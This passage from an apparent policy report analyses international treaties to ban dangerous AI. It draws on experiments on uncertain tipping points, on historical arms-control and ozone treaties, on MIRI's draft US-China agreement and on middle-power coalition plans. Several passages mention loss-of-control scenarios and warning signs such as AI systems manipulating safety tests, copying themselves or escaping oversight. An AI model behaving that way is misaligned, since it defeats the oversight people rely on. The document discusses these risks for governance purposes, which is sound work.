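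When players knew that the danger point was 150 chips, 18 of the 20 groups avoided disaster. In ten of the 20 groups, the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, and all ten succeeded. In each of the two groups that failed, one player contributed far less than promised.

For the other 20 groups, the danger point could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised wheel determined it after everyone had contributed. None of these groups avoided disaster. On average they contributed fewer than 80 chips, about half as much as the groups that knew the danger point. About four in five players also contributed less than they had pledged, whereas almost everyone in the groups that knew the danger point contributed at least as much as they had pledged.

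Within the uncertain range, each extra chip cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to the player who bought it. With the usual 5 cents, the player gained 20 cents from a chip that cost €1 if it was an expensive one. The same chip was worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group should have bought it. Cooperation collapsed because no player had a reason to buy it alone.

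In a follow-up with 500 students, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty would make cooperation fail. Their theory predicted that groups would succeed if the range of uncertainty was narrower than about 16 chips and fail if it was wider.

| Danger point, in chips | Groups that made certain of avoiding disaster | What happened in the others |
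|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | Disaster occurred. |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | Each had at least a 30% chance of escape. |
| 140 to 160 | None | Disaster occurred in every group. |
| 135 to 165 | None | Disaster occurred in every group. |
| 100 to 200 | None | One group cut the risk by seven percentage points. |

Uncertainty of about 3% either side of the middle value weakened cooperation, and uncertainty of about 7% destroyed it. Nobody can say nearly that precisely how capable a self-improving system must be before people lose control of it. If governments behave like these students, each may go a little further than is safe, even if they all agree that the danger is real.

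Some red lines avoid this problem because they ban a specific act. A government does not need to estimate a danger point to tell whether it has given an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. The problem mainly affects bans that depend on how capable a system is, such as those on self-improvement or on help with biological weapons.

Drafters can replace an unknown danger point with a known legal limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in training. States then know what counts as a breach, but the limit alone gives them no reason to comply. Players in the groups that did not know the danger point did know that 200 chips would make them completely safe, and about a third of them proposed that target. The groups still fell far short, because stopping at 199 or even 150 carried no certain punishment. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend backing a legal limit with penalties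 in the form of trade restrictions.

The finding about the size of the loss is more encouraging. Governments may not need to agree on exactly how bad an AI disaster would be, as long as they all expect it to be very bad. The experiment did not test what happens when some participants doubt there would be a disaster at all. It may be too pessimistic about cooperation, since the students played for real money only once, while governments can watch each other for years and adjust. It may also be too optimistic, because no player could gain by crossing the danger point first, and a government racing to build powerful AI believes it can gain by doing so.

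### How easily should a party be able to leave?

A state deciding whether to join will also consider how it can leave. In 2002, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a bilateral agreement with Moscow that limited missile defences. According to Finke, President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered protection against attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. The United States thus left partly because of threats from outside the treaty, and an AI agreement between the United States and China could end the same way.

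Finke's proposal of four months' notice is meant for this situation. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took four months, so a party that gave notice as soon as an outsider began building could resume development when the facility opened. A party that noticed the construction two months late would resume two months after the opening.

Four months is a fairly short notice period for withdrawal. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites have shorter ones. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Finke justifies the short period partly by assuming that the parties can neither prevent nor predict an outsider's build-up of computing power. Parties that could track chips reliably would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. If no outsider had a realistic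 chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Omitting a withdrawal clause would not entirely prevent parties from leaving. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without such a clause, but it may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke suggests that an outsider's chance to overtake the parties could count as such a change. This argument may be hard to sustain, since people drafting AI agreements already discuss that possibility.

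The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants to make leaving much harder. Under its proposed agreement, a departing state would have twelve months in which it must help neutralise its large chip clusters and anything else that would let it build superintelligence. If it still tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could impose sanctions, interfere with its computers and, in the end, seize or disable its hardware.

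Finke's clause lets a careful party leave and resume development so that an outsider doesn't overtake it. The MIRI team wants to protect everyone else from the state that leaves, so its clause takes away that state's means of development. An easy exit from a ban on social scoring would do other countries little harm, but with a weakest-link risk, a state that leaves with its data centres intact becomes the kind of hold-out that the treaty was meant to prevent.

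But strict terms may keep that state from joining. A government that thought it might one day need to race would hesitate to promise to dismantle its data centres before leaving, and it might reasonably doubt that a rival would keep the same promise. Disputing the terms of exit can also achieve little once a state has decided to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal as valid, but it built nuclear weapons anyway, despite severe sanctions.

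## How have earlier prohibitions fared without major powers?

Seven treaties adopted since 1968 offer a partial test of these ideas. They cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines, and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each started without at least one important state, and several important states are still outside some of them.

| Treaty | Participation threshold | Important states outside | Rules on non-parties | Result |
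|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 others | France and China until 1992; India, Israel and Pakistan throughout | Nuclear exports to them require international safeguards | Nine states have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 22 states, including the same three powers | France and China until 1984 | No trade penalty for staying out | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
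| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | China until 1991, India until 1992 | Ban on trade in the controlled chemicals and some products | Parties have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | Russia for the first six months; Egypt, Israel and North Korea still | Ban on trade in the most dangerous chemicals | Parties destroyed 72,304 tonnes of declared weapons, but Syria used some after joining |
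| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia | None | Not in force, but tests on only ten occasions since 1996 |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Any 40 states | The United States, Russia, China and India | No penalty for staying out | Parties destroyed over 55 million mines, but five have left |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any 50 states | All nine nuclear-armed states | No penalty for staying out | No nuclear-armed state has disarmed under it |

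### A test ban that never took effect

The test-ban treaty has the most demanding threshold of the seven. The 44 named states are those that helped to negotiate it and had nuclear power or research reactors. China, Russia and the United Kingdom wanted the list to include India, Israel and Pakistan, so that none of those three could go on testing while they themselves stopped. India refused and blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member has a veto. Supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

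Thirty years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing to run it. The treaty cannot enter into force until China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States ratify it. The American Senate voted it down in 1999, by 51 to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

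Nuclear testing has nevertheless almost stopped. States carried out more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before 1996, or about 40 a year. Since then, the CTBTO has counted confirmed tests on ten occasions, all by states that never signed the treaty. North Korea was responsible for six, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026), and India and Pakistan carried out the others in May 1998.

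The treaty does not fully explain the halt in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*, and the United States stopped in 1992, in both cases years before there was a treaty to sign. Each country had already tested hundreds of weapons, and a general halt made it harder for newer nuclear powers to catch up.

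Although the treaty has not entered into force, its signatories have built a monitoring network. More than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are running, and it has detected all of North Korea's declared tests. But parties can demand an on-site inspection only once the treaty is in force. This limit began to matter in 2026, when the United States accused China of conducting a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The seismic data are inconclusive, as Daryl Kimball explains in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and nobody can send inspectors to settle the matter.

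President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. Both deny having tested, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). In November 2026 a Russian envoy repeated that Moscow would respond proportionately to any American test. The halt in testing has lasted because each power expects the others to keep to it, so an accusation that nobody can check may end it.

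### Bans that made it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals such as CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. It took effect in January 1989, less than sixteen months after adoption.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year. The parties later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-parties and importing listed products that contained them, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party was exempt from these restrictions if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the same limits. This exemption was an early form of jurisdictional certification, and it made the restrictions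 depend on a non-party's conduct rather than its refusal to sign.

Poorer states with low consumption received ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out. They argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and should pay for the switch. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund financed by the richer members to cover the additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and today every member of the United Nations is a party. Because the fund and the trade ban were introduced at about the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

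Universal membership in the Montreal Protocol did not prevent cheating. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although official production had ended. Scientists later used measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, scientists can eventually detect emissions that factories don't report.

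The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a low threshold for entry into force can put pressure on a large state. The convention needed 65 ratifications from any states, so it could have taken effect without the United States or Russia, which held the largest stocks. Parties may not trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with non-parties. Since April 2000 the ban has also covered a second group, which includes ingredients for nerve agents and mustard gas. Exporters can sell a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, to a non-party only with a certificate from its government about the end use.

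Hungary deposited the 65th ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1996, which meant the convention would take effect six months later. Because it restricted chemical trade with non-parties, American chemical companies stood to lose foreign sales if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention took effect. Russia ratified in November. However, the United States had already decided in the 1980s to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so the trade rules were pushing a government that was already partway to accepting the ban.

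In 2023 the convention's implementing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, confirmed that the parties had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, but this did not cover undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the organisation's investigators later held its air force responsible for further chemical attacks. Any party can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

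### Major powers inside, with mixed results

The Biological Weapons Convention included the leading military powers from the start, as many people want an AI treaty to do. It took effect in 1975, after the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had all ratified it. But it has no inspectors. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of those three powers (Russia now holds the Soviet seat) can veto any action.

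The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work in supposedly civilian research institutes, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. Parties spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose its biotechnology companies' secrets. Developers of frontier AI could raise both objections to inspections of their own work.

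The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons. The other parties promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. According to Finke, they accepted such intrusive checks because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, before France and China, two of the five nuclear powers it permitted, had joined. France announced that it would behave as if it had joined. China made no such promise and, by American accounts, helped Pakistan design a bomb. The two states had the same legal status but did very different amounts of damage, depending on whether they were willing to share their knowledge of nuclear weapons.

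Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may not sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-party without a nuclear arsenal unless international safeguards cover the sale. This rule proved too weak in 1974, when India exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and since 1992 they have generally required buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. But in 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the United States, which wanted a closer partnership with it. India gained access to the market without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons.

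North Korea worked toward nuclear weapons while it was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, and by 1992 inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it one day before the required three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it claimed that it had only that one day of notice left to serve. It tested its first weapon in 2006, while parties still disputed the withdrawal.

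President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa dismantled its own before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Threats, force and American security guarantees explain some of this restraint. The parties met to review the treaty in April 2026 during a war that Trump called necessary to stop Iran, itself a party, from obtaining a nuclear weapon.

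### Bans without the largest military powers

Canada and other middle powers negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty outside the usual disarmament forum, so that the large military powers could not veto it. It bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. States adopted the text in September 1997, and it took effect in March 1999.

Landmine Monitor (2025), published by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reports that 94 parties had finished destroying their stocks by 2025, more than 55 million mines in total. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by more than fifteen years. More than 50 parties lack adequate national laws to enforce the ban.

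The Mine Ban Treaty seems to have had some influence on non-parties. In 2025 Landmine Monitor listed twelve non-parties that produced mines or had not renounced production, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing them. The United States and Israel, also non-parties, were not on the list. American restraint began before the treaty, with an export moratorium in 1992, but Washington relented under pressure in late 2024 and announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine.

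Other non-parties ignored the ban. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has laid them every year since monitoring began in 1999. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, a five-year high. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a party, accounted for about half of them, based on figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The treaty has protected people mainly in the countries that joined it, which is still a large benefit because mines usually harm people near where they were laid.

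Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia or lie near it, then left the Ottawa Treaty because of the security situation in their region. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). These departures, and Lebanon joining that year, left the treaty with 162 parties.

The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines and Finland intends to produce a million from 2028. If both go ahead, they will acquire more than a quarter as many mines as the treaty's parties together had destroyed. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies.

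Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under article 20, a state that is at war when its six months' notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine instead declared in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, a step Landmine Monitor considers unlawful. The drafters had foreseen that a government would most want to leave in wartime. Their clause kept Ukraine formally a party, but it has not stopped Ukraine from producing and using mines.

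The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons took the same approach with a weapon that very few states possess. It entered into force in January 2021 and now has more than 70 parties. Supporters hope to stigmatise nuclear weapons over decades, and they can point to banks and pension funds that no longer invest in companies that make them. So far no nuclear-armed state has joined, and China has greatly enlarged its arsenal since 2017.

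### How much did the treaties cause?

States prefer to join treaties that require what they already do, so a high rate of compliance may show only that compliance meant little change. For example, of the 72 parties to the mine ban that had not completed the destruction of a stockpile, only Greece and Ukraine still had one to destroy, so about 70 probably had no stockpiled mines when they joined.

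Similar doubts apply to the other treaties. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. When governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, large chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for CFCs. The American government also estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost even if other countries did nothing, so the United States had little reason to free ride.

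The European withdrawals from the mine ban come close to a natural experiment. The treaty's text stayed the same, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the ban riskier to keep for five of its neighbours. Those five left, while parties far from Russia stayed. This fits the view that the ban held where it posed little risk to a state's security. But Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict, and the five had kept the ban for years even though it weakened their defences somewhat.

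Evidence that a treaty changed behaviour is strongest where a country outside it moved to join soon after the incentives changed. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol within two years of the agreement on funding, and the US Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty days before American companies would have been left outside it. The evidence is weakest for the test ban, because the two largest testing programmes had stopped before the treaty existed.

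### How AI differs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an export-control arrangement as models for a global system that could halt the training of dangerous AI. The comparison supports the paper's case that states can combine law, inspections and supply controls. It provides less evidence on whether such a system could start without a major power, because the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States and Russia were both parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention within its first year.

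The commercial stakes also differ. The nuclear and chemical treaties left the civilian industries legal and banned a military product that few companies needed to sell. CFCs had a large civilian market, but substitute gases cool refrigerators just as well. Some AI red lines also leave companies with an equally good product to sell, such as a chatbot that refuses to help with biological weapons. Self-improving systems would be much harder to replace, because the banned ability might be what investors are paying for.

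Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement would also have less physical evidence to check. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion. A chemical weapons stockpile sits in bunkers until it is destroyed, and replacing it takes time and factories. But a developer that promises to delete a model can keep a copy on a small drive. Biological weapons are the closest parallel, because the same laboratory can do permitted and forbidden work, and the treaty banning them is the one that a major power violated on the largest scale.

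Al Ramiah and colleagues propose regulating computing power, which inspectors can count more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. Very large data centres are hard to hide, so in this respect AI may be easier to police than biology. But better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less computing power each year, so a fixed limit gradually stops covering dangerous systems. The paper therefore recommends that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit.

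Earlier treaties contain useful models for updating an agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds every party without a new round of ratifications. The chemical weapons treaty also has a shortcut for updating its lists, but adding Novichok nerve agents to the list in force still took 27 months after attackers used one in England in March 2018. The fastest of the seven treaties took more than fifteen months from adoption to entry into force, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the lag between American and Chinese models.

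Governments may also change their minds about AI sooner than they did about nuclear weapons or ozone, as Finke expects. None of the treaties in Finke's survey specifies when the problem would count as solved and the whole agreement should end. This omission mattered little for mustard gas, which nobody expected to become safe. But developers may learn to control a kind of system that a red line forbids, and a party that thinks they have will want the ban lifted while others still consider it essential.

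### When partial participation worked

States that stayed outside a treaty did the least damage when they could not undo what its parties had achieved. A country that clears its minefields is safer even if Russia and China keep their mines, and a ban on social scoring would similarly benefit a country whose neighbors allowed the practice. France did little harm to the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it behaved like a party. An open-weight model that helped people make biological weapons would be more like China's help for Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, except that anyone with a suitable computer could use it.

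When outsiders could undo a treaty's benefit, its early members needed something the outsiders wanted. The Montreal Protocol's members had export markets, substitute technology and money, and the threshold kept the penalties from starting until enough large consumers had joined. Members of the chemical weapons treaty could cut off trade that mattered to an American industry. The nuclear suppliers had similar leverage over India but lost it when the United States, the most powerful of them, put another goal first. An AI coalition without either leading power would have to show that it controls something comparable and that its members will keep withholding it, even from a friendly state.

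States outside a treaty also needed an acceptable way to comply. China and India could switch to other chemicals because other countries paid for it. Poland could find no substitute that it trusted against a Russian invasion, and no fund would have changed that. When rivals held back without a treaty in force, as with nuclear tests, they relied on being able to detect each other's breaches. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command needs the same mutual confidence, but the seismometers that detect nuclear tests can't detect the software in a command centre.

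None of these arrangements stopped India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, which their governments thought necessary for survival. If the United States or China came to see self-improving AI the same way, incentives like those that brought China into the Montreal Protocol would probably be far too small to persuade it to join a ban.

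## Must the United States and China be in from the start?

The Montreal Protocol brought in China and India because its members could offer money and withhold trade. Supporters of an AI agreement disagree about who could put similar pressure on a superpower. Some think the United States and China must start together, while others want smaller countries to start and bring the two in later. Opponents of a treaty think binding limits would do harm no matter who started them. The argument is mainly about frontier AI and loss of control, since a ban on social scoring can work in one country even if others don't adopt it.

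### A treaty run by two governments

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft of an agreement centred on the United States and China. Its parties would promise not to build superintelligence. Because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build one, they would also give up large training runs and some kinds of research. MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as a bilateral agreement "to be later joined by other nations".

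An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would decide by consensus, so either government could block any decision. The council would set policy, fund the budget and appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and checks training runs. In an emergency the head could change the limits alone, but only for thirty days unless both governments agreed. Other parties could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

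The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | The developer needs no approval. |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer must show its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. |
| Above 10²⁴ | Parties ban the run, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine. |

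The ban on further training of an existing model would start at 10²³ operations. Developers have already passed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both countries would therefore have to stop frontier development, though people could keep using existing models.

Parties would also have to move any large group of AI chips into a monitored facility. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even at full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer could do little with a few hidden chips.

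Other governments might resent a treaty that two states can change without them. Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can act quickly and could admit other states with power over AI development. The vetoes are a more serious problem. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which the draft expects both states to use.

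Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object if Taiwan signed an agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Which hold-outs could the treaty survive?

Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries". The MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which they belong, also writes that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker". The two statements are compatible because a halt can extend to a country that refuses to sign, if that country cannot get the chips it needs to train a frontier model.

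The draft would therefore require every party to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop development in countries that have not joined. Parties would also bar their citizens and companies from funding, equipping or providing training for banned research anywhere, so that a laboratory could not escape the ban by moving abroad.

Withholding chips works only against hold-outs that depend on the treaty's members for them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, China had 15%, and all other countries together had about 10%. A coalition of the United States and China could probably keep chips from most other countries, but no coalition could cut off the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. It is less clear whether a coalition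 could cut off China, which already has many chips and is trying to build its own supply chain. "Partial adoption" therefore means a treaty that includes both the United States and China but lacks some smaller states.

Even weak hold-outs could become dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The draft bans some research for this reason. A state outside the treaty could continue that research, though with fewer chips for experiments. The MIRI team thinks such a state would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing power, but worries that a few leading researchers could move there and shorten that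 time.

The Indian Express argues that a regime without China would become a Western club and prompt Beijing to set up a rival bloc with its own standards. It cites UN talks on cyber security, in which experts first met in 2004 but produced eleven voluntary norms only in 2015, and concludes that such norms require the main adversaries to take part. China's open-weight models are a separate reason to include it. But a Chinese signature would affect only future releases, so this reason applies mainly to systems more capable than today's.

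### Could two rivals agree?

Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to accept a halt. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) supports this with examples of wartime alliances. Churchill, a lifelong opponent of communism, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Governments have also accepted enormous costs in an emergency. At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40% of American output.

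In those cases the enemy was already attacking, and neither ally hoped to control the invading army. A government may well hope to control a superintelligence that its own companies build. MIRI accepts that critics could call the threat unclear, or not really external, but answers that the threat will become clearer with time. The plan therefore depends on a warning that frightens the two rivals enough to unite them and comes early enough for them to act.

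So far the United States and China have discussed AI incidents rather than limits on AI. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. Before their November meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

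MIRI also suggests that governments work toward its draft in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that, while testing verification methods together. The incident channel resembles one of the early steps, but it doesn't commit either side to the later ones.

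Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes something less drastic than a halt. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that fights money laundering. She doubts that the two countries will soon agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but argues that neither gains from systems that copy themselves, escape oversight or help cause a biological disaster.

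Under Wagman's pact, the United States and China would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI systems carry out on their own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of computing power. If the signs showed danger growing faster than the safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause specified work. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, so she asks only that cheating be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each side does better by complying.

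Inspections and penalties are a reasonable answer to distrust because they can make each side more confident that the other will hold back, even if the governments still dislike each other.

Measuring the warning signs could be harder than agreeing on them. Scher and colleagues argue for strict limits now because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop a dangerous ability, so restrictions triggered by warning signs might come too late. Some signs are also visible only inside a company. Independent evaluators could work there, but Wagman notes that they would solve the problem "inside the lab, not between strategic rivals". Governments are more likely to sign her pact than the MIRI draft because it asks them to give up much less, but it relies more on measurements that a rival could dispute.

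### Starting with the middle powers

The case for starting without the superpowers rests on a forecast in *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*. If AI systems learned to do most of the work of improving AI, the country with the best systems would improve them fastest, and its lead would grow until no other country could resist it. According to the paper, such a race would end with one state dominating the rest, people losing control of AI, or a war that begins when a state that is falling behind attacks the leading one.

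Middle powers have little chance of winning this race. They could support a superpower, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower would have to win, keep control of its systems and avoid a major war, and even then middle powers would have no protection if their patron turned on them. The paper considers the future much harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate its own development, and in that case middle powers would have less reason to take drastic measures.

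The same researchers have proposed an agreement that middle powers could start themselves. It would use checks like those in the MIRI draft and add a plan for bringing in states that refuse those checks. The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Before then, a government could show it was willing to join without having to confront a superpower almost alone.

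Members would also agree in advance which kinds of AI research crossed a line and which penalty would follow, and they would all impose that penalty at the same time. The penalties would range from trade restrictions to complete economic isolation, and the agreement would recognise a right of self-defence in extreme cases. Outsiders would know what to avoid because the penalties were set in advance, and acting jointly would spread any retaliation across the whole membership.

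The United States and China would join later, as the disadvantages of staying out grew. At some point, one of them could damage its rival more by joining the coalition than by continuing to race. The other would then face the rest of the world alone and have a strong reason to join too. This applies the tipping point from Barrett's work to two very large states.

The population rule prevents a group of rich countries from bringing the agreement into force on their own. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and Australia have well over 20% of world output but only about 9% of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large developing countries to join.

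However, the rule does not count control over AI chip supply. States could meet both conditions without Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The proposers believe a fifth of the world economy could put meaningful pressure on a superpower. If it could not, members would bear the cost of penalties that had no effect on any state's plans, as in the earlier example of a treaty that takes effect below its tipping point. A third condition, based on a share of the chip supply chain, would reduce this risk but give a few states a veto.

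### Would the coalition hold together?

The United States could pressure members one at a time. It could threaten one with tariffs or offer another privileged access to its best models, and early defectors might get the best terms. The proposers concede that their first version does not deal with this. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, but ultimately rely on members' conviction. They argue that it would be hard to buy off a government that expects to lose its independence even if superintelligence goes well.

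Some advisers want middle powers to help a superpower rather than resist it. Forethought, a research organisation, published a plan in which countries such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would help the United States beat China in return for continued access to frontier AI. To hold the United States to the bargain, these countries would need to be able to turn to China instead, and ultimately to threaten to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment.

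That plan uses the same leverage as the coalition, but for a conflicting purpose. A country cannot promise to withhold chips from any superpower that races and also offer them to the superpower with better terms. If a single important supplier chose the private deal, the coalition would lose much of its power. Forethought does think middle powers should demand a pause if the United States were heading for total dominance, but it warns that Washington might refuse, since a pause gives up a great deal if the risk of losing control is low.

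Penalties would also hurt the members imposing them, because many of their companies and public services depend on American technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology and market size to keep some independence, but that their most realistic opportunity is in industrial AI and robotics. Strength in those fields would help them survive losing access to American technology but would give them little direct leverage over a frontier laboratory in California.

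Chatham House suggests that middle powers with existing industrial strengths specialise in one part of the AI supply chain until others cannot do without them. This would give leverage to individual states rather than to the coalition. The states with the most to contribute to the coalition would also have the most to offer in a separate deal.

Timing may be the most serious difficulty. The proposers warn that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach, because it would accept huge temporary losses for a chance of total victory. Nordhaus found a similar limit in his climate simulations, where tariffs that secured cheap commitments failed to secure expensive ones. The coalition therefore has to act before the superpowers are sure they can build superintelligence. But at that stage middle powers have less evidence of danger, and their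 voters may not see why they should risk a trade war.

The Indian Express suggests a gentler way to begin. Middle powers would set up common testing thresholds, incident reporting and a scientific body, designed so that the United States and China could join later. Members would face less retaliation than under the coercive plan and could start sooner. But both countries would have to want to join, and the article reports that at the UN Security Council, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI.

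### The case against a binding treaty

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, support talks between governments but argue that "it would be foolish for the United States to tie its own hands". They start from the premise that AI will strengthen whichever countries lead in it, and that the United States leads now. They think fears about democracy and new weapons of mass destruction are exaggerated, and they note that AI already helps with medicine, science and cyber defence. On this view, a treaty would give up these benefits for doubtful protection.

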